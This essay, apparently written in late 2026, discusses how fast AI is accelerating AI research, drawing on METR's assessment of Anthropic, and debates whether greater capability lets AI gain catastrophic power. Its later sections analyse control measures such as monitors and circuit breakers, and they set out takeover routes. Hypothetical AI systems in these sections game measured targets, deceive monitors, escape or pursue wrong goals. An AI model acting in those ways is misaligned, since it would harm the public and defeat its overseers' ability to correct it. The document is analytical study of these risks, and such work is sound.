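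The analogy is good evidence that AI can become excellent at well-defined research very quickly, but weaker evidence about the whole loop of AI improving AI. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, while an idea for training a better large model may need a test that costs millions of dollars. If small experiments reliably predict what works in large models, the two fields are similar enough for Patel's argument. If they don't, AI systems could become as good at AI research as at mathematics and still spend much of their time waiting for results.

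The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil, one of the better-known doubters, gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 per cent. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

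## How fast is AI speeding up AI research, as measured so far?

Until late 2026, outsiders testing for self-sustaining acceleration had only what AI companies chose to publish. The closest outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, and figures for training compute and headcount. They also interviewed about fifteen people, according to extracts thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

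METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which reflects only the statistical noise in one way of analysing the scores, because it also allows for the chance that the scores are a poor guide to progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

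Estimates of the speedup depend heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi considers it untenable, once the internal models are included, to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The public models alone would still allow that argument.

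The result surprised METR's team, which had expected diminishing returns and thought a clear acceleration would need a remarkable increase in some input other than compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These expectations make it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for, although some of its staff still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

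### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A company can progress faster because it buys more chips, hires better people or has a run of good ideas. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would be adding about 70 per cent of the old rate and everything else about 20 per cent. If it is only 1.3 times as fast, AI would be adding about a quarter of the old rate.

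The 80 per cent figure is a judgement that is not based on an experiment. METR ruled out one cause, then found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. It also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, so AI may be sustaining an acceleration that something else started. Training compute is also only one kind of compute. Whitfill and Wu worried about a bottleneck in the compute available for experiments, and a laboratory could increase that compute without training its final models on more chips.

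If METR's attribution is right, it counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, in which more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments. Either AI helped researchers get more out of each experiment, or Anthropic could run many more experiments.

METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic also removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't use it to reach a firmer conclusion.

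### Problems with the baseline and the index

An unusually slow starting period would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If Anthropic's earlier years were unusually slow, and an ordinary year would have brought 13 points, the speed-up over the ordinary rate is only about 1.5 times.

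When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would mean that some of the apparent doubling never happened. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The index also favours tasks that a computer or a language model can mark. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts the acceleration might be confined to these tasks and might not extend to "messy" ones that are harder to define. In a March 2026 study listed among METR's *Notes*, AI agents fixed faults in real software, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed a well-known coding benchmark's automatic tests.

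This limitation supports Lambert's complaint that AI is best at raising a measurable score. But Patel argues that AI research has unusually clear measures, so speeding up only well-specified tasks might be enough to speed up the research. METR's index is not enough to settle the dispute over self-improvement, because it does not measure how much of the work of building a model is well specified.

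The 1.9 figure could also be too low. METR notes that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, that automating more research tasks could speed up progress again, and that the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in practical use. METR does not claim that these points cancel out the reasons for thinking the figure is too high.

### The missing evidence

The terms of the visit allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could state its broadest conclusions about risk, but it says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

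Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable if the loop is as strong as METR thinks it may be, but withholding the details also suited Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

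METR takes no money for such assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. Nothing suggests that Anthropic dictated the result. But only one outside group has seen the redacted charts, and another competent group might draw different conclusions from them.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version of the report was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial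 compared with the uncertainty in either number, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's safety rules set thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the report, saying that Anthropic seemed to have already passed the level its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

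### Delegating tasks, automating research and speeding up progress

In September 2026, Arvind Narayanan argued that delegating tasks, automating a process and making faster progress are different things. A laboratory can delegate most of its programming to AI while people still decide what to try and whether it worked. It can automate a whole process but gain little speed if that process wasn't the bottleneck. It can also progress faster without automation, by hiring more people. Measurements of AI in research tend to cover only one of these, but people in public debate often treat them as evidence for all three.

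Anthropic's index of AI-led research concerns the first two. The company reported in September that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most internal research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data is weak support for that projection. Laboratories presumably hand over the easiest tasks first, and the trend is not evidence about the tasks that remain. In February, before most of this rise, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simple eight-parameter model to predict 99 per cent automation in about 2032.

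In METR's interviews, Anthropic staff said that AI currently speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. AI can therefore make a research team much faster even when the team is far from full automation.

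Kirgis and colleagues tested the more autonomous kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with an OpenAI model led to much the same outcome. The study covers only two cases, and its models are older than those METR examined, but the finding fits the interviews at Anthropic, where people were still directing most of the work.

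Estimates of how much faster individuals work vary far more than METR's figure for the company:

- On average, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express). These came from informal polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence.
- Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line of that code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.
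- In a METR survey described in its *Featured Research*, the median of 349 technical workers said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large.
- A forum essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, compared with 1.4 at the start of 2026. It appeared before Anthropic announced Mythos.

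People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Even if every answer were accurate, a twelvefold gain for a person need not mean a twelvefold gain for the company. A researcher who writes code twelve times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for a training run. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is about what one would expect if some of the self-reports were too high and bottlenecks like this limited the company's gain.

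### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Before METR published its report, two calculations had found that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself. At the 15 per cent threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, the help from each gain in capability just offsets the added difficulty of the next. They estimated the actual figure at 9 per cent, three-fifths of the threshold.

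A loop of that strength still speeds progress up. Suppose that staff and chips keep growing as before, and would have produced one point of progress without any help from AI. That point makes AI more useful, which brings another 0.6 of a point, which brings 0.36 more, and so on. The total approaches 2.5 points:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

Naam's September calculation was more sceptical. His shortfall of a factor of five to ten puts the loop at only 0.1 to 0.2 on the same scale. The two calculations need not define the loop in exactly the same way, but the scale shows what each would lead one to expect:

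| Strength of the loop (1 = self-sustaining) | Speed-up once the pace settles | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | Naam, if the loop must be ten times stronger |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | Naam, if it must be five times stronger |
| 0.5 | 2 times | Illustration |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Above 1 | None: the pace keeps rising | Self-sustaining acceleration |

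METR's 1.9 corresponds to a strength of a little under 0.5 if AI caused all of the acceleration, and slightly less if it caused 80 per cent. That is much closer to Cunningham and colleagues' value than to Naam's, and it is below the level at which the loop would sustain itself.

But the table describes a settled pace, and METR measured a single year. A sudden improvement in tools can raise the pace for a while even if the loop is weak. Suppose coding agents double researchers' productivity and then stop improving. Progress speeds up at once, then slows towards its old rate as the easier ideas run out. One fast year could be the start of that pattern. Naam's figure would be hard to defend if Anthropic kept up the doubled pace for several years. METR's lower estimate of 1.3 would be only slightly above what his figure allows even now.

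Cunningham and colleagues treat the rise in research productivity per point as the most important input. At 15 per cent a point, productivity doubles about every five points, and at 9 per cent about every eight. In the new staff polls, Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity had doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If those reports were accurate and the newest model scored less than five points higher, the loop would already have passed the threshold. But METR gives the polls little weight, so they are a poor basis for replacing the 9 per cent figure. Anthropic's index also may not use the same points as Epoch's.

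The November report therefore does not give a better value for either side of the calculation. It does make a very weak loop less likely, because AI apparently caused most of a doubling in pace and METR did not observe strongly diminishing returns. The judgement that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself still stands, but it now rests on data from before the latest models.

### What would show that r exceeds 1

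A doubled rate is evidence of acceleration, but the returns to research, r, could still be above or below 1. If AI did all the research, the strength of the loop would be r, and with an r of 0.5 the pace would eventually double and then stop rising. At present AI does only part of the work, so the loop is weaker than r. This means r might already exceed 1, but its full effect would not show until AI can do the tasks that people still do. METR also sees a significant risk of further acceleration, but its reason is that it observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns.

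The most direct test would be to hold staff and chips constant and see whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose two laboratories have fully automated their research, and each has just doubled its software's efficiency in twelve months. If neither adds chips, the next doubling will take more than twelve months at the laboratory where r is 0.5 and less than twelve at the one where r is 1.5. If both keep adding chips, they can progress at similar rates for some time.

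Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for an experiment, but researchers could estimate how much progress the additional staff and compute should have produced, and check whether the remainder keeps growing. METR has seen many of the figures needed for this, but Anthropic has not published them. McCandlish promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed. The report would be most useful if it separated algorithmic progress from growth in experiment compute, and gave the pace for each quarter instead of an average before and after October 2025. If the pace rose once and then levelled off, that would suggest a better set of tools. Further rises with each new model, while other inputs grew no faster than before, would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

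A laboratory such as Anthropic could also measure AI's share directly. It could give randomly chosen teams its newest model and the others last year's, then compare how much each team's methods improve a large training run. This would slow down the teams using the older model, but it would replace METR's guess of 80 per cent with a measurement. Repeating the experiment with each generation of models would show whether AI's help is growing faster than the problems get harder.

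## Does greater intelligence bring the power to cause a catastrophe?

Even if the feedback loop becomes strong enough to sustain itself, and AI companies end up with systems far better than people at mathematics, programming and planning, those systems would still have to gain control of money, machines, weapons or institutions to cause a catastrophe. Critics who doubt that this would happen can accept most of what the companies say about technical progress. They expect capable systems to gain power slowly, and only with a great deal of human help. Their opponents think a large enough gap in ability would overcome most of the obstacles.

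### One general ability or many

François Chollet, who created a widely used machine-learning library, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. His arguments appear at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system and cannot grow without limit as a "brain in jar". He said that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations of hands, a mouth and moving eyes, and that children who grow up outside human culture do not acquire language or ordinary human reasoning. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who disliked the essay, lists another of its claims, that people with extraordinary intelligence do not achieve correspondingly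 extraordinary things, and suggests von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples.

Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. He inferred that intelligence exists only in relation to particular problems, and that human intelligence specialises in being human. MIRI replied that the real world contains mostly orderly problems, and that some methods cope with far more of them than others. Its example is predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a simple rule gives the chance that the next flip is heads:

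(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a probability of about two-thirds for heads. Someone who already knew the coin's bias would predict better at first, but the rule soon does about as well, and it works for a coin with any bias. A person is more general still, because people also notice repeating patterns such as heads, tails, tails. None of these methods works in every imaginable world, but some are clearly more general than others.

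This is a good answer to the theorem, but it does less to answer Chollet's point that minds depend on their surroundings. MIRI's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than human players, who had a vast store of past games to study. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play as many games as it needs, while nobody can simulate a drug trial or a national economy nearly as well.

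Chollet does not seem to doubt that general machine intelligence is possible. He says on his website that he co-founded Ndea, an AI laboratory, and ARC Prize, which tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles. His main interest is algorithms capable of autonomous abstraction, which he equates with general intelligence. His summary of the 2017 essay on the same website still attributes the idea of an intelligence explosion to a "profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of self-improving systems. In a later podcast, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real, but said that improving one part of a system usually makes another part the bottleneck.

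### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about surroundings, but apply it to what AI could do to the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, is the fullest statement of their view. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

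Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. In their view, people would lose control in two steps. Capable systems would first acquire a great deal of power, then use it against people. Those who fear superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on keeping capable systems from acquiring that much power.

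They also consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply compares intelligence to size. It may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Likewise, it may be unclear whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew.

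An imprecise comparison can still be meaningful when the difference is large, but this does not show that AI will outclass a person who uses AI. Comparing AI with a person who uses it can, however, hide a loss of control. Suppose an AI writes better business plans than any manager, and a manager approves every plan without understanding it. The AI alone performs no better than the two together, even though the manager contributes nothing. Control depends on whether the manager could recognise a bad plan and stop it.

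A reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology* (2026), makes the same objection with an example from chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, according to the reply, the human had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but attribute it to speed, which they think matters in few other tasks. The reply cites protein structure prediction as a counterexample, where speed was not the obstacle and DeepMind's AlphaFold raised accuracy from about 40 to about 90 per cent.

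Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that could decide part of this dispute. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The LessWrong reply considers both predictions close to failing:

- *Forecasting*: It cites the Forecasting Research Institute for the finding that language models have passed the median member of the public and trail the best human forecasters by about 20 per cent. A straight-line projection has them drawing level by the middle of 2027.
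- *Persuasion*: It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is at some risk of being proved wrong, but AI matching the best human forecasters would not refute it. AI would have to do meaningfully better than trained people, and they were most confident that it would not do so against teams of people using software. Winning a debate is different from persuading someone to act against their own interests. The reply cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These are grave harms, but they don't show how AI compares with a trained human manipulator.

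The AI Futures Project finds it suspicious that people would already be exactly at the limit of what is possible. It notes that in 1980 one might have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters, but later work identified people who did much better. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in September that better data and tools can raise the limit, and that people will have those tools too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe forecasting as a task where trained people using simple software already extract almost all the available information. This is an empirical claim, and a team of AI systems would refute it by consistently beating the best human teams that use AI.

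### From invention to everyday use

Even if AI does surpass people at many tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects to arrive slowly. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from invention into products, workplaces and institutions. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, divides the process into four stages:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
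|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

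A model can advance quickly at the first stage without progress at the others. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of people taking the bar exam, but practicing law is different from answering exam questions. Electricity is the main historical example. Its benefits still barely appeared in productivity statistics nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it.

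Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still depended on decades-old statistical methods. Epic, a health software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, and failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly.

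Developing products also requires real-world experience, which is slow to collect. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, mastered its games in hours, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each improvement had to be safe enough for the road before it could produce the data for the next. The AI Futures Project responds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours. It thinks AI has needed so much longer because current systems learn inefficiently from data, and it sees no reason why future systems could not learn at least as efficiently as people.

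This reply is strong for driving, since human learners show that the task doesn't require two decades of data. It is weaker when the delay comes from the process being studied. A drug may take five years to show its side effects, however intelligent the person or machine reading the results. An AI might choose better drugs to test or find early signs that predict the later effects, but that would only shorten the wait.

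Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about products quickly became outdated. In 2025 they wrote that people still had to code the many parts of a recommendation system by hand, despite better general methods. By 2026, AI was writing a large share of this kind of code. According to the LessWrong reply, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code.

Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in 2026 that AI now writes most code, but that the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before. He divides cognitive work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result, each about a third of the job. Even if AI made execution instantaneous, output could rise by only half. In practice, he finds that deciding and delivering have expanded to fill some of the time saved. Mounk asked what would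 stop AI from taking over those parts too within three, five or ten years, perhaps in companies designed around it. Current employment figures cannot show whether that will happen, because with today's systems people still make most of those decisions.

### Adoption so far

People who call AI's spread unprecedented and people who call it ordinary often cite similar surveys. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI. The personal computer spread more slowly, reaching 20 per cent within three years. But AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a forty-hour week. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise such figures as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but they may hardly use it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at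 length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day.

Figures for doctors differ even more. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used some form of AI, often to transcribe notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. They think even this more serious use is sensible, because an unreliable program can still help a doctor notice an error. Whether AI has spread quickly in medicine therefore depends on whether one counts transcription, advice or decisions.

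For most of the economy, these figures support Narayanan and Kapoor. But they date mainly from 2024 and early 2025, so they are poor evidence of how intensively people use the much more capable agents of late 2026. Software engineering, where adoption has gone furthest, suggests that AI can take over a large part of an occupation's daily work within a few years without eliminating the occupation.

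The AI Futures Project objects that average adoption is the wrong measure, because the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Its scenario depends on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face few regulations and know how to use their own models. METR found that AI has probably helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast, which supports the point about laboratories, at least for that company. In one survey, 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, though that could include routine drafting as well as important decisions.

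Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI progresses very fast inside laboratories, its benefits and risks both come from deploying it, and a system cannot remove outside limits by improving its own design. For example, medicines designed by a brilliant AI system might still need years of trials. But if capability rises in months and institutions adapt over decades, laboratories could hold systems far more capable than anything the rest of society had learned to supervise. Slow diffusion would then not reduce the danger from a system that escaped or was stolen. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

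### Keeping control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of advanced AI with methods that engineers already know. They recommend auditing systems before and during use, monitoring them for unusual behaviour, and adding circuit breakers that stop them at a set threshold. They also recommend least privilege, a computer security principle that gives a system access only to what its task requires. For example, an AI that pays a company's bills might be able to propose payments but not raise its own spending limit. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a faster, less safe competitor.

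Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage better control of AI systems, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. If a robot stole paper clips when asked to fetch some quickly, its owner would not trust it with more important work. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out differently, because the harm was harder to trace to a product, competition made companies less careful, and regulators acted slowly.

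The AI Futures Project agrees that these controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would hold against something much more capable. A good password stops an ordinary criminal but may not stop a national intelligence service. An intelligence service also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal, which computer security cannot ensure. By this analogy, developers need both good controls and AI systems that would not try to defeat them.

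Both sides may be right about the systems they have in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without aligning its aims "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but they start from the premise that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. Someone who rejects that premise has little reason to share their confidence. They acknowledge that one can accept their economic argument without their safety argument. Hospitals' caution in buying software, for example, doesn't show whether a monitor could catch a system trying to deceive it.

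Their analysis also excludes military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a large omission. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A bank has reason to delay deploying an unreliable system, because it would lose money and customers. An army that expects its enemy to attack first may deploy one anyway rather than wait a year for a safe system.

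### When a few users are enough

Most arguments about diffusion concern how many people use a technology and how deeply, but a malicious use may need only one group. Even if 99.99 per cent of organisations took twenty years to adopt a dangerous tool, the remaining 0.01 per cent could do harm in the first year.

AI can help with many small steps in a cyberattack. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes an attacker who uses it to search social media for a company's employees, choose targets, write each target a personal message and exploit the passwords they give away. A request for one persuasive email can look the same whether its purpose is marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect that training models to refuse such requests will do little beyond discouraging casual attackers. They put more trust in email filters, secure browsers and operating systems, and staff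 training. They don't claim that slow adoption prevents misuse.

But these defences also have to spread. The attackers may be a handful of people with no regulator, purchasing department or customers to protect, while the defenders include hospitals and other cautious institutions of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor cite as slow adopters. Suppose a software company announces a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations use, and each week half of those still exposed install the fix. If criminals need four weeks to build a working attack, 625 organisations are still exposed when it is ready. If AI cuts the work to one day, about 9,060 are exposed. To reduce that number to 625, half of the organisations still exposed would have to install the fix every six hours.

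Sometimes one defender can protect everyone. A software company might use AI to find a flaw before releasing a program, or update every copy automatically. Google has added language models to its tools for fuzzing (feeding a program unusual inputs until something breaks) to find flaws in widely used open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that giving defenders powerful AI often gives them the advantage over attackers. This seems most likely for modern software that its maker can update centrally, and least likely for old hospital equipment or industrial machinery that operators can rarely switch off.

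Even 9,000 successful break-ins would not by themselves be a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic. The attackers would have to cause lasting failures of power, water or food supplies over a large area, while engineers worked to isolate the damage and run equipment by hand. Slow diffusion offers some protection here, because a computer attack cannot directly switch off a pump that no computer controls. That protection shrinks as organisations connect more machinery and employ fewer people who can operate it manually. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a similar danger in a single AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device, since its misbehaviour could destroy an enormous amount of data.

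Biological weapons also need few users, and the LessWrong reply calls them the most concrete catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on stopping attackers when they buy materials or order genetic sequences. Unlike a computer attack, a contagious pathogen could spread far beyond its first targets without further work by the attackers. Slow adoption of AI by pharmaceutical companies would not prevent that.

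### Losing control gradually

A catastrophe could also come from the gradual adoption of AI, without an attacker or a sudden jump in capability. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a world that hands more and more decisions to systems trained on what people can measure. A police force might reward a system for reducing reported crime, and the system might make crimes harder to report instead of preventing them. At first, people could notice and correct this. As such systems came to manage more of the economy and government, people might gradually lose the ability to understand or fix what was going wrong.

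The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risk, an overt takeover by AI, from accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller harms build up. Her accumulating threats include "severe vulnerabilities and systemic erosion of econopolitical structures", as quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. An economy with weakened institutions and insecure computer systems might fail to recover from a shock that a healthier one would survive. Narayanan and Kapoor say their concerns are broadly similar. They worry about inequality, surveillance and the decline of a free press, but they doubt that these would lead to an existential catastrophe, and they give less weight to attackers than Kasirzadeh does.

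*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, proposes a mechanism that could make the loss permanent without any AI system planning it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do more of what people contribute, institutions have less reason to respond to them. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages loses money when its citizens are too ill or angry to work, but one that gets its revenue from a few heavily automated companies can ignore them for longer. Wealth from those companies could also buy influence over politics and culture, which would make it harder to vote for a correction.

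Narayanan and Kapoor offer a possible answer. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing the results, so people would remain necessary. Yet they also describe a constant temptation to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, and they rely on the resulting errors to discourage it. Errors would discourage it less if AI became reliable. A company has a commercial reason to pay for oversight while its AI makes costly mistakes, but once mistakes are rare, it saves money by removing the overseers, even if society loses some of its ability to change direction.

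Gradual change leaves more time to respond. Voters could demand a share of AI companies' profits, courts could require human decisions, and unions could resist the removal of oversight. But people do not always use such time well. Narayanan told Mounk that research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with the massive effects of social media. The AI Futures Project points to climate change and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, both slow problems that would have been easier to handle earlier. These examples show that societies can be slow to correct a gradual harm, but they are far from showing that people would permanently lose control of their institutions, which the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires.

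### Which risks remain without a fast takeoff

Denying a fast takeoff counts heavily against one story, in which a single system gets so far ahead in a few months that nobody else can respond. It has less effect on the others:

| Route to catastrophe | Does it need a fast takeoff? | What slower progress changes |
|---|---|---|
| One AI outruns all rivals and seizes control | Usually | Rivals and governments have time to catch up or intervene |
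| Many AI systems with the wrong goals gain influence over years, as Carlsmith's argument allows | No | Developers see more failures, but the systems also get more responsibility |
| A small group uses AI to attack | No | Defenders have longer to prepare |
| Institutions stop depending on people | No | People can resist earlier, but they may not notice the loss |

Slow progress in AI can suddenly change how much harm it causes. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. An AI with an 80 per cent chance of success at each step completes the attack about 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, it succeeds about 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, about 90 per cent of the time. Each improvement might look modest on a test of single steps, even though the attack has gone from usually failing to usually working.

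## Would AI systems seek power that nobody gave them?

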